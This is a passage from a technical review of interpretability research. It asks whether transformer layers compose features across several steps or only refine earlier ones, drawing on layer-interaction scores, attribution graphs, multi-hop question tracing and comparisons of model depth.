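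One can get the same number from four runs. With both layers the result is 2, with layer 1 alone 1.5, with layer 2 alone 0.5, and with neither 0.5, and $2-1.5-0.5+0.5=0.5$. This version extends to any set $T$ of layers. Let $F^S(h)$ be the result of running only the layers in $S$, in their usual order. Then

$$U_T(h)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|S|}F^S(h)$$

For three layers, this takes the result of the full run, subtracts the results of the three pairs, adds back the three single-layer results and subtracts the untouched input. Whatever a smaller set of layers can account for cancels out. (Droste and colleagues used the same alternating sum to rank feature triples in Pythia-160M.)

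Suppose layer 1 writes $a=1$, layer 2 writes $b=1$ and layer 3 writes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$. Layer 3 writes 1 if both $a$ and $b$ are present and 0 otherwise, so the joint part of the three layers is $1-0-0+0=1$. If layer 3 wrote $a+b$ instead, the joint part would be $2-1-1+0=0$, because layer 3 would depend on each of the other layers separately. A chain in which layer 2 responds to layer 1 and layer 3 responds to layer 2 also has a three-layer joint part, even if every response is linear.

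To compare models, Kim and Lim divide the length of the joint part by the length of what the last layer in the set actually writes:

$$\hat U_T=\frac{\lVert U_T\rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{last}}(F^{T\setminus\{\text{last}\}}(h))\rVert+\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score isn't a share of the last layer's work and can exceed 1, because the joint part mixes the real write with writes from hypothetical runs. For two neighbouring layers it is the relative change that Csordás and colleagues measured by skipping a layer, but averaged over tokens. The new elements are the larger sets, the comparison across training, and an experiment that removes the joint part alone.

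Elhage and colleagues had run a narrower test in a 2021 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread. In a two-layer attention-only model, they removed the paths on which one attention head moves information that another head has already moved, and this had little effect. But they held the attention patterns fixed, so the test excluded cases where one head determines where another attends. The model's induction heads work this way.

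### Growth during training

Kim and Lim studied five Pythia models (410 million to 6.9 billion parameters), OLMo-1B and Amber-7B, whose developers released checkpoints saved during training. They measured every window of two to six neighbouring layers on Wikipedia text. For Pythia, they compared the untrained network with the checkpoint at step 64,000 of 143,000. For OLMo-1B and Amber-7B, they started from the earliest released checkpoint.

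The score rose in all 35 combinations of model and window size. The smallest increase was 1.62-fold, for pairs of layers in Pythia-1B, and the largest was 64.4-fold, for sets of six in Pythia-6.9B. In Pythia-1.4B, the scores stayed near their starting level until about 2.1 billion tokens of training. In Pythia-410M, the strongest interactions ended up in a band of fairly early layers, just after the first few.

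Larger updates alone might explain some of the enormous ratios for large windows. *Do ResNets Route?* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves for an idealised residual network that the joint effect of $k$ blocks shrinks at least as fast as the $k$-th power of the size of their updates, when the updates are small and smooth. The score divides this effect by the last layer's own write, which removes one factor. If training only made every layer's update $c$ times as large relative to the stream, we would expect the score to grow by a factor of about $c^{k-1}$. In the table, we estimate $c$ from the growth for pairs and apply it to the larger windows.

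| Layers in window ($k$) | Amber-7B score, early → late | Growth | $1.71^{k-1}$ | Pythia-6.9B score, early → late | Growth | $1.80^{k-1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 → 0.52 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 0.30 → 0.54 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 0.12 → 0.36 | 2.98 | 2.92 | 0.11 → 0.54 | 4.84 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 0.06 → 0.32 | 5.26 | 5.00 | 0.05 → 0.66 | 12.6 | 5.83 |
| 5 | 0.04 → 0.32 | 8.92 | 8.55 | 0.03 → 0.99 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
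| 6 | 0.03 → 0.37 | 14.1 | 14.6 | 0.02 → 1.40 | 64.4 | 18.9 |

Amber's scores grew almost exactly as much as compounding predicts, so its larger windows add little to the result for pairs. Pythia-6.9B's scores grew much more than predicted, and OLMo-1B's grew less (16.5 times for six layers, against a prediction of 36). The prediction is rough because the late scores are no longer small. Kim and Lim also acknowledge that their score doesn't correct for the size of the earlier layers' writes. Larger writes could produce much of the growth without the layers working together in any new way.

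### Removing only the joint part

A joint part could exist without affecting the output. To check, Kim and Lim computed $U_T$ for a window during an ordinary run, subtracted it from the stream just after the window's last layer, and ran the remaining layers as usual. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same place.

Removing the joint part did more damage than the random vector in all 35 cases. For three layers of Pythia-6.9B, it multiplied perplexity by 809, while the random vector doubled it. This raised the model's perplexity from 19.3 to over 15,000, at which point it had more or less stopped predicting text. Other margins were small. In Amber, removing the joint part of four layers multiplied perplexity by 1.1, against 1.04 for the random vector. For six layers of Pythia-6.9B, the factors were 1,253 and 898, so a change of that length ruins the model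 in almost any direction.

A random vector is also a weak control. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that GPT-2 small responds less to a completely random direction than to one drawn to match how real activations vary, and responds most to directions that subtract part of the current activation. The joint part is part of the current activation, so removing it might do more harm than random noise even if its being joint made no difference. A fairer control would subtract an equally long piece of what the last layer writes on its own.

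Another group had already run a version of this experiment to make models faster. If we remove the joint part of two layers, what remains is

$$h+g_1(h)+g_2(h)$$

which is the result of running both layers side by side on the same input. Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, did this to Llama 2 7B for 13 consecutive pairs at once, between layers 4 and 29. Perplexity rose only from 6.2 to 9.1. Running layers 17 to 27 all side by side, which removes every interaction among them, gave 9.3.

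These results are hard to reconcile with the Pythia figures, where removing the joint part of just one pair multiplied perplexity by 6.6 to 14.5. The models and texts differ, but the choice of layers probably matters more. Calvo González and colleagues left out the first few layers, where even a little rearrangement does serious damage. Kim and Lim don't specify which windows their deletion figures cover. If the figures are averages over the whole model, a few early windows with extreme damage could dominate them. Separate figures for each window would be more useful.

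Perplexity may also understate how much Llama's layers depend on each other. When Calvo González and colleagues paired layers 10 to 28, accuracy on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, fell only from 78.2% to 73.7%, but accuracy on the harder MMLU exam fell from 45.8% to 35.2%, about halfway to the 25% expected from guessing.

### Similar layers interact less

Kim and Lim also compared the joint part of each pair with the similarity of the two layers' representations, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures how similarly two layers arrange the same tokens relative to each other. In all seven models, more similar pairs tended to have smaller joint parts, with correlations from −0.19 in Pythia-6.9B to −0.66 in Pythia-1B.

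Some of this is expected, because a layer that writes very little barely changes the stream and gives the next layer little to respond to. But the two measures can give different results when used to choose layers to prune. In Amber, high similarity did not predict which blocks of layers were safe to remove. Removing the pair of layers it ranked safest raised perplexity from 11.0 to 55.7, while removing the pair it ranked riskiest raised it only to 26.9. The joint part gave a better ranking in Amber, but it fails too. In Pythia-1B, layers 1 and 2 had the weakest interaction of any pair, yet removing them raised perplexity from 30.4 to 233.1, because a layer can matter a great deal without interacting with its neighbour.

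### Refinement that depends on earlier layers

The results are strong evidence against the view that layers make independent corrections that simply add up. Veit and colleagues had inferred from their deletion experiments that the layers of residual image networks don't strongly depend on each other. Yan and colleagues have since computed the joint part for every possible set of blocks in two such networks. Totalled by set size, the joint effects were largest for sets of five blocks in the eight-block network and ten in the sixteen-block network, partly because there are many more middle-sized sets than small ones. Averaging the outputs of all the smaller network's subnetworks gave the same answer as the full network for only 0.6% of images, so the full network doesn't simply average its subnetworks.

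However, layers that refine a feature can still depend on each other. Suppose the stream is a number that should reach 8, and every layer moves it halfway there by adding $g(h)=0.5(8-h)$ to the current value $h$. Starting from 0, three layers add 4, 2 and 1. Each layer brings the number closer to the target, and none creates anything new. But layer 2 would have added 4 if layer 1 hadn't run, so their joint part is $2-4=-2$. Dividing the size of this joint part by the 2 that layer 2 actually adds gives a score of 1.

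The same thing happens with three layers. The full run gives 7, each pair gives 6 and each single layer gives 4, so the joint part is $7-18+12-0=1$. The last layer adds 1, and the score is again 1. In fact it is 1 for any number of layers. If each layer covers a fraction $\alpha$ of the remaining distance, the score for $k$ layers is

$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{k-1}$$

With steps of 40%, this gives 0.67 for two layers and 0.44 for three. A very simple form of refinement can therefore produce a score near 1, which Kim and Lim describe as a large interaction. Real models don't follow this formula. As the window grows, Pythia-410M's scores fall from 0.62 to 0.54 and then rise to 0.98. But the size of the scores doesn't rule out refinement.

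This matters because in the best-known refinement accounts, those of Greff and colleagues and Jastrzębski and colleagues, each layer's refinement depends on the layers before it. The halfway rule is a step of gradient descent on the loss $(h-8)^2/2$ with step size 0.5. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) shows how a transformer can do a more powerful version of this. In its construction, each layer performs one step of Newton's method on an estimate, so $k$ steps need $k$ layers plus a few for setting up and reading out the answer. These layers depend on each other completely, yet they only make one estimate more exact.

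Two other measurements on Pythia leave the question open. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, found that training aligns the directions that different layers are most sensitive to, and the directions they respond in, especially in neighbouring layers. This would fit a model that repeats similar steps. Liu and colleagues found that neighbouring layers of Pythia-410M add vectors with little correlation in direction. They took this as a sign that the layers don't follow a smooth path, and eventually concluded that most layers average out each other's errors. But a layer that computes a conjunction and writes it in a new direction would also show little correlation with the previous layer, even though it depends entirely on that layer.

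### Backups, erasure and rescaling

A later layer can also depend on an earlier one because it serves as its backup. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after researchers disabled one attention layer, another compensated. In the earlier example, layer 41 writes a feature only if layer 40 hasn't. Layer 41 writes nothing in an ordinary run, so the score divides the length of a whole feature by almost zero and comes out very large, even though the two layers are duplicates.

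Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that several families of models, including Pythia, partly compensate when a single attention head is disabled. The amount of compensation varied a lot from token to token. One cause was neurons that normally cancel part of what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, disabling the head lowers the score by only 0.3, because the neuron no longer has anything to cancel.

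Another cause was normalisation, which by their rough estimate made up for about 30% of a disabled head's direct effect. Normalisation can create a joint part between unrelated layers. Suppose layer 1 adds a perpendicular vector of length 3 to a stream of length 4, making its length 5. After Norm rescales the stream, a feature of strength 1 has strength 0.2 instead of 0.25. If layer 2 copies that feature, it writes 20% less because of layer 1, and the score is 0.25. Untrained Pythia networks score 0.30 to 0.43 for pairs, so some dependence between layers arises without training.

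Rushing and Nanda cautiously favour iterative inference as part of the explanation for self-repair. In this account, several heads can do the same job, and a later one does it if it still needs doing. They also note evidence that this doesn't apply everywhere. For example, induction heads didn't seem to have backups.

Taking the same alternating sum over inputs instead of layers is one way to identify composition. If the stream contains a part that depends on two inputs jointly, some nonlinear step must have combined them. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) applied this to prompts with three inputs, $A$, $B$ and $C$, and removed different joint parts from the last token's stream. Removing the part due to $A$ and $B$ together lowered accuracy at earlier layers than removing the part due to all three, while removing the parts due to the other two pairs had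 little effect. One would expect this order if the model first combined $A$ with $B$ and then combined the result with $C$. The layer-based measure can't reveal this, because it shows only that one layer affected another, not what information they combined.

### Limits of the measurement

Kim and Lim studied only adjacent layers, so they would miss most of the long-distance interactions that Csordás and colleagues found in Llama. The compute needed also grows quickly with window size, since a window of $k$ layers requires $2^k$ runs.

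Running some layers without others also produces streams that never occur in normal use, and the model may respond to them erratically. Setting a layer's write to zero is arbitrary too, because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. In the first example above, layer 1 adds 1 to every input, so its write carries no information about the text. The joint part is still 0.5, because layer 2 needs that constant to exceed its threshold. If we replaced layer 1's write with its average instead of removing it, the joint part would be 0. Kim and Lim's scores could therefore include a good deal of dependence on such constants.

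Kim and Lim also leave open whether the growing interaction between layers makes models more capable. It might let a model compute things it couldn't before, or it might be a by-product of learning problems that need several steps. Both could be true, and comparing checkpoints can't settle the question because nearly everything about a model changes as it trains. They suggest varying the number of sequential steps a task requires, or tracking when particular abilities and interactions appear.

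## Tracing problems that need several steps

Questions that take several steps test composition fairly directly, because the researcher knows what the intermediate answers should be. If a model finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas by working out the state first, a representation of Texas should appear in the residual stream before one of Austin, and replacing it with a representation of another state should change the answer. Longer chains should also use more layers, though perhaps not many more, since the doubling method described earlier needs only one more layer for four hops than for two.

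### Induction heads

The simplest well-understood case takes two attention layers. Suppose a text mentions "Maria Lopez" and, some pages later, "Maria" again. An induction head lets the model predict "Lopez", even if the name never occurred in its training data. In an earlier layer, another head copies information about each token to the token after it, so the vector at "Lopez" also encodes that the previous token was "Maria". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Maria" uses this information to attend to "Lopez" and raises the score of "Lopez" as the next token.

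A single layer can't do this, because the vector at "Lopez" doesn't contain the label until the earlier head has written it. The label then determines where the later head attends, so this is composition in the strict sense. But it needs only two layers, so it is little evidence of what the other 78 do in an 80-layer model.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, answers a question about stored facts. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have worked this out in two steps or memorised a link between the two cities.

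To find out, they built an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that were active on this prompt and how they affected each other. They replaced the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, and added an error term wherever its output differed from the real one. They also fixed the attention patterns at the values the model had used. With attention and normalisation fixed, the input to a feature $t$ is a simple sum over everything earlier that affects it:

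$$\text{input}_t = b_t + \sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$, $w_{s\to t}$ is the combined strength of the direct paths from $s$ to $t$, and $b_t$ is a constant. Each product $a_sw_{s\to t}$ becomes an arrow in the graph. The researchers then removed features and arrows that contributed little to the answer and grouped the remaining features by meaning.

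In the resulting graph, a group of "Dallas" features activates "Texas" features, and a group for the word "capital" activates "say a capital". These two branches both lead to "say Austin". If a "say Austin" feature received 3 from each branch and needed 4 to fire (these numbers are invented), it would have the same form as the conjunction "$a$ and $b$" in the earlier worked example.

Because the graph describes a replacement for the model, Lindsey and colleagues checked it by changing features in the model itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

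In the most informative test, the researchers first ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. When they then suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Other replacements also worked, though some that weren't US states had to be activated more strongly. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin couldn't produce these answers, so the later layers must be able to look up the capital of whichever state is represented in the residual stream.

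The graph also shows direct arrows from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to recall the answer and compute it at the same time. The swap doesn't show how much each path normally contributes, because the researchers pushed the features well outside their usual range. The direct path may also be weaker than it looks. A cross-layer transcoder can hide intermediate steps, as in Lange and colleagues' toy model, so some of the apparently direct effect of "Dallas" could pass through "Texas".

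The model also refines its prediction on the same prompt. In late layers, one feature is active when "Austin" is the likely next token but lowers that token's score. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features like this regulate the model's confidence, though they aren't sure why such features are so common.

They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published examples from these successes. The Dallas graph therefore shows that this kind of composition exists in a production model, but not how common it is. The graph also doesn't explain why attention moved particular information to the last token, because the method takes attention patterns as given. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to explain those patterns.

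Anthropic researchers have since tried a less selective test. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change to the stream at layer $l$ affects the final layer, on average, at the same token and later ones:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

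The average covers a thousand prompts. Multiplying a stream vector by $J_l$ and applying the output step gives a list of words the model is disposed to output, now or later. The lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. After that they often name concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the output, and in the last few layers they switch to the predicted next token.

When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. This is hard to explain if middle layers only refine a guess at the next word. But the experiment suppressed many concepts at once, so it doesn't show that the model uses them one after another.

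### Hidden two-hop questions

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the order in which models carry out the steps. They generated 82,020 queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to get from the song to John Lennon (the bridge entity) and from him to Yoko Ono. For each of six models, they studied a sample of 172 to 656 questions that the model answered correctly.

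To read the stream, the researchers used Patchscopes, a method that gets the model to describe its own activations. They take a vector from the question and insert it at the placeholder that ends a second prompt, after a few names with descriptions. If the model continues with "John Lennon", the vector counts as encoding him. The table gives the average layer at which this first worked for the bridge entity (at the last token of "Imagine") and for the answer (at the last token of the question). The final column gives the average layer at which an MLP's own output first ranked the predicted token highest.

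| Model | Layers | Bridge entity | Answer | MLP promotes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 25.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 68.0 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 20.5 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 22.4 |

In every model, the bridge entity appears in earlier layers than the answer, as composition requires. However, Patchscopes found the bridge entity in only 46–75% of the correctly answered questions. Patchscopes can also make a result seem to appear in an earlier layer than it does, because the inserted vector passes through further layers of the model. If the vector contained only "John Lennon" and "spouse", those further layers might retrieve "Yoko Ono".

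Biran and colleagues also checked whether information moves from "Imagine" to the end of the question. They blocked attention between the two positions in seven layers at a time and looked for changes in the answer. They also searched the last token for traces of the bridge entity. At least one method detected the transfer in 78–97% of correctly answered questions, typically around layers 10 to 15 in the smaller models and layer 29 in Llama 3 70B.

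Models often fail a two-hop question even when they can answer each hop separately. Biran and colleagues suggest that the model may find the bridge entity linking the two hops too late, after the layers that store the second fact. In four of the six models tested, the bridge entity appeared later on failed questions than on correctly answered ones, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

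A more direct test was back-patching, which copies a vector from a later layer back to an earlier one at the same token, then reruns the model from there so that the earlier layers can process it. For 32–66% of the failed questions, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. But a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs to try, so some of these successes may be due to chance. It would help to know how often the same search produces a particular wrong answer.

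*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes a similar pattern in GPT-2 and LLaMA models, where lower layers select the relevant statements and higher layers carry out the reasoning.

### When a model recalls the answer instead

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without composing the two facts, because it may have seen "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" together often enough to link them directly. Biran and colleagues therefore tested each question with the song removed, and again with the word "performer" removed, and discarded any question that the model still answered correctly. This catches some shortcuts, but it would miss any memorised link that the model uses only when given the full question.

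In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues instead excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. One of their questions is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that had seen her name alongside that country in training could answer without working out the year.

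Tests on longer questions have produced evidence against a strict sequence of steps. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops, and kept only those where the model got both the full question and each individual fact right. They compared the layer where the first bridge entity appeared at the question's subject with the layer where the answer appeared at the last token.

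| Hops | Llama 3 8B: first bridge | Llama 3 8B: answer | GPT-J 6B: first bridge | GPT-J 6B: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 5.37 | 9.47 |

In Llama, the answer to a four-hop question was decodable more than a layer before the first bridge entity. If the model worked through the hops in order, the bridge entity should have been decodable first. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers retrieve many related facts in parallel, including some from the end of the chain, and that attention in deeper layers selects the relevant one.

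The evidence for inversion is less clear than it first seems. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity still came before the answer on four-hop questions, on average, although the model answered only 42 of these correctly. Patchscopes readings from shallow layers are also noisy. The prompt mentions Syria, an American actor and a South Korean company, so it could easily lead the model to name a country whatever vector the researchers insert. If the answers to long chains are often countries, the method would sometimes find the right answer by chance. The result for Llama held after Liu and colleagues filtered out suspicious readings, but a control with vectors from unrelated questions would be more convincing.

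They also replaced individual activations with ones from a run in which they had added noise to the subject. In GPT-J, replacing early activations at the last tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than replacing those at the subject, especially on longer questions. In Llama 3 8B, replacing those at the subject lowered it more. GPT-J, the weaker model, may therefore rely more on a direct association between the question and the answer. A model that knows each fact a question requires may also have memorised the final answer, so when an answer appears without its intermediate steps, the model may have recalled it rather than composed it in an unusual way.

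### Do harder problems use later layers?

Csordás and colleagues looked for evidence that models use more layers on harder problems and didn't find any. In a test they call residual erasure, they replaced one token's residual stream at one layer with an average taken from other texts, then measured how much the answer's probabilities changed. If erasing a number after layer 40 makes no difference, the model has already read whatever it uses from that position. In Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, all the numbers in a multi-step calculation mattered until about the middle of the model and hardly at all afterwards, although one might expect the numbers for later steps to stay important through more layers.

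Integrated gradients gave a similar result. This method moves an activation gradually from a neutral baseline $h'$ to its actual value $h$, and adds up how strongly the answer's score $F$ responds:

$$(h-h')\cdot\int_0^1\nabla F\big(h'+\alpha(h-h')\big)\,d\alpha$$

The pattern was less clear for a two-hop question, but the second half of the model still showed little effect. Qwen 3 models used more of their layers than Llama did, but again used about the same number for early and late steps.

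Csordás and colleagues conclude that no composition takes place, but erasure can't quite establish this because it shows when information leaves a token, not when the model uses it. All the numbers could reach the last token by the middle of the model and then go through several steps at that token. Lindsey and colleagues often found this shape in their graphs, with earlier tokens involved only in early layers and the last token involved throughout.

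To compare many problems, Csordás and colleagues defined a depth score, the average layer number weighted by importance:

$$d=\frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

The importance $e_l$ measures how much skipping layer $l$ at earlier tokens changes what later layers compute at later tokens. In a four-layer model with importances 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is $20/10=2$. If harder problems raised the importances of the last two layers to 3 and 2, the score would be $27/12=2.25$.

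They calculated the score for 20 random examples at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 20 at each number of hops in MQuAKE. The score didn't rise with difficulty or the number of hops.

A score of this kind can miss a single circuit. Suppose all 80 layers of a model have importance 1, which gives a score of 40.5. If a harder problem doubles the importance of layer 60, the score rises only to 40.7, a change too small to detect with 20 examples per level. The score also counts only effects on later tokens. In the Dallas example, if the step from Texas to Austin happens at the last token, its main effect is on the next word, and the score gives it almost no weight.

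*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* also found that depth use stayed about the same from easy to difficult tasks. Models trained to write out long chains of reasoning didn't use more of their depth either. A model can write thousands of tokens on a competition problem without any one of them requiring a long internal computation, which makes these results less surprising.

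Training can change how much depth a model uses. When Csordás and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on arithmetic, later steps of a calculation did use more depth. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on similar problems considerably raised their average measures of depth use, but in individual examples only the last one or two tokens before the answer changed much. Averages over layers can therefore exaggerate a change in depth use as well as hide one.

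### Chains of family relations

Curth and colleagues used a task in which the model has to work through a whole chain of relationships before producing one token. A two-hop story might say that Anna has a son called Ben and Ben has a sister called Clara, and end with "Therefore, Clara is Anna's". The next word should be "daughter". They generated 100 stories for each length from two to ten hops and tested models with up to 14 billion parameters.

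They first applied the logit lens at the last token. In every model, family words became prominent around two-thirds of the way through the layers. In most of the smaller models, correct answers first appeared at the same layer regardless of the story's length. In several larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they appeared several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. This is evidence that longer problems take more layers, though refinement could produce the same delay.

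Their other experiment traced where the model used each relation. They took a story, changed one relation (a brother to an uncle, for example), and ran both versions. Then they inserted one vector from the original run into the run on the changed story, at a particular layer and token, and measured how far the original answer recovered:

$$\text{recovery}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{changed}}}{D_{\text{original}}-D_{\text{changed}}}\right)$$

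Here $D$ is the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one. If $D$ is 4 for the original story, −2 for the changed one and 1 after the insertion, recovery is 0.5. High recovery at the relation word means the model hasn't yet copied the necessary information from it to later tokens. High recovery at the last token means the information is already there.

In pretrained models, information generally left the relation words at earlier layers in longer stories. The models therefore used more layers to combine information, by starting earlier rather than finishing later. Information also tended to reach the last token at earlier layers in longer stories, although this didn't hold in a version of the test with more varied relations. A measure that detects only shifts to later layers would miss this adaptation, or even show it as a decrease.

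Curth and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories in two ways. LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, added small adjustments to the attention weights, while full fine-tuning changed every weight. The models learned the task with both methods.

| | Pretrained | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers appear later for longer stories | In some larger models | No | Yes, especially in larger models |
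| More layers combine information in longer stories | Generally | Yes | Yes, and over more of the model |
| Works on 11–15 hops after training on 2–10 | Not tested | Yes | Accuracy falls |
| Keeps general language ability | Yes | Yes | No |

The fine-tuned models also passed information from one relation word to the next, which suggests that they combined relations while processing the story. In the fully fine-tuned models, information from the last relation reached the final token first and information from the first relation reached it last, as one would expect if information from the start of the story had to travel through the relations in between.

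The comparison suggests that having to handle ordinary language limits how many layers a model can use for one problem. LoRA left the early detokenization layers free of this kind of mixing, as in the pretrained model. Full fine-tuning used those layers for family relations too, sacrificing the model's other abilities. It may also have left no spare layers for longer stories, which would explain the drop in accuracy beyond ten hops.

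### Layers that do both

Many of the findings for and against composition concern different layers, so they conflict less than they seem to. Biran and colleagues could decode the answer by about the midpoint of all six models, but the MLPs promoted the answer token considerably later. In Llama 3 70B, the two hops appeared around layers 27 and 31 of 80, and the MLPs ranked the answer highest around layer 68. A model could therefore compose facts in its first half and refine the output in its second. Csordás and colleagues put the boundary in roughly the same place in Llama 3.1 70B. However, Patchscopes can place the answer at too early a layer, so some of the second hop may happen later than these averages suggest.

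The same layer can also play both roles on different prompts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an 8-layer transformer on invented facts. Every fact appeared on its own in training, but only some, the "practised" facts, also appeared in two-hop questions. On new two-hop questions, the model reached perfect accuracy when both facts were practised, and later improved on those where only the second was. When the second fact was unpractised, its accuracy stayed near chance, even though the model had learned the fact.

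The bridge entity was clearly decodable by layer 5, and the final answer began to emerge after that. To test whether the model used the entity, Zhang and colleagues replaced the layer 5 vector with one for the same entity taken from a different fact. As training went on, the model gave the right answer after this swap more often, and its accuracy on new questions rose at about the same time. Replacing the vector with noise lowered accuracy.

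Zhang and colleagues then tried to predict the final layer from layer 5 with a linear map. This worked almost perfectly for single facts, so the upper layers were only translating an answer that the lower layers had already found. It worked much less well for two-hop questions, because the upper layers still had to combine the bridge entity with the second relation. They had learned to do this only with practised facts. Training the upper layers on the unpractised facts, presented as internal vectors rather than words, substantially improved accuracy on the failed questions.

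A researcher who tested this model mostly on single facts would conclude that its upper layers refine existing features. Averaging results over ordinary text could lead to the same mistake if few predictions require a hidden second step.

Practice might also explain a result in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), which fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. They can't have memorised the full answer in the mixed case, so their successes there are good evidence of composition. The failures suggest that a model can store a new fact without being able to use it as a step in a longer computation. Pretraining may have given the models enough practice with the real facts to use them this way.

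## Comparing models of different depth and design

Experiments on a single model can show how its layers depend on each other, but not whether a shallower model would compute the same things. To find out, researchers can check whether a deeper model has features that a shallower one lacks, or does the same work in smaller or more accurate steps. Comparing models that differ in design or training can help show whether weak late layers are common to all transformers or result from how people usually build and train them.

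### Predicting a deep model from a shallow one

Csordás and colleagues compared two Qwen 2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers, the other with 14 billion parameters and 48 layers. They trained a separate linear map $f_{lm}$ from every layer $m$ of the small model to every layer $l$ of the large one, more than 1,300 maps in all, and measured the relative error of each:

$$\frac{\lVert h_l^{14B}-f_{lm}(h_m^{1.5B})\rVert}{\lVert h_l^{14B}\rVert}$$

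If the large model did new kinds of computation, they expected many of its layers to be hard to predict from the small one. Instead, each layer of the large model was easiest to predict from the small model's layer at the same relative depth, so layer 24 of 48 corresponded roughly to layer 14 of 28. They concluded that the large model is more likely a "stretched out" version of the small one than one that does entirely new computations.

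Some of the diagonal would probably appear whatever the middle layers did. In both models, the stream starts with the current token and ends with a prediction of the next one. Any two models that make this change gradually should match best at similar relative depths. These two models also share training data, which makes them likely to learn many of the same features.

A good average fit can also hide new features. Suppose 1% of the large model's squared activation length comes from features that the small model lacks. A map that misses all of them but gets everything else right has a relative error of only $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$. Predicting individual features would be more informative. A linear map can't compute "$a$ and $b$" from $a$ and $b$, so it should fail on that feature unless the small model also computes the conjunction.

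The belief-propagation experiments described earlier showed that even a perfect match wouldn't rule out composition. Csordás and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one pair of models. In a separate analysis of 132 openly available models, they found that depth predicted benchmark performance even after controlling for width. Extra layers therefore seem to help, although the models came from different developers and differed in other ways.

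### How loss falls with depth

If extra layers mostly repeat each other's work, adding them should lower the loss along a predictable curve. Before looking for this curve, Liu and colleagues measured how far each layer turns the residual stream. In Pythia-410M, the middle layers all turned it by similar small amounts for 99.6% of tokens. The other 0.4%, usually the first tokens of documents, hardly changed in those layers.

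In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the residual stream by a smaller angle on average, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. The first and last layers turned it by a large angle regardless of the model's depth. Liu and colleagues treat the smaller angles as evidence against composition, but a hierarchical computation spread over more layers would produce the same pattern.

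They then split the loss $L$ into parts due to limited width $m$, limited depth $\ell$ and limited training data $D$, plus a part $L_0$ that no model can avoid:

$$L=L_0+c_1\,m^{-\alpha}+c_2\,\ell^{-\beta}+c_3\,D^{-\gamma}$$

They fitted this formula to about 200 data points from the Chinchilla models, which Google DeepMind trained to study scaling. The fit gave a depth exponent $\beta$ of $1.2\pm0.3$ and matched the measured losses with an average error of 0.4%. An exponent of 1 means that doubling the number of layers halves the part of the loss due to limited depth.

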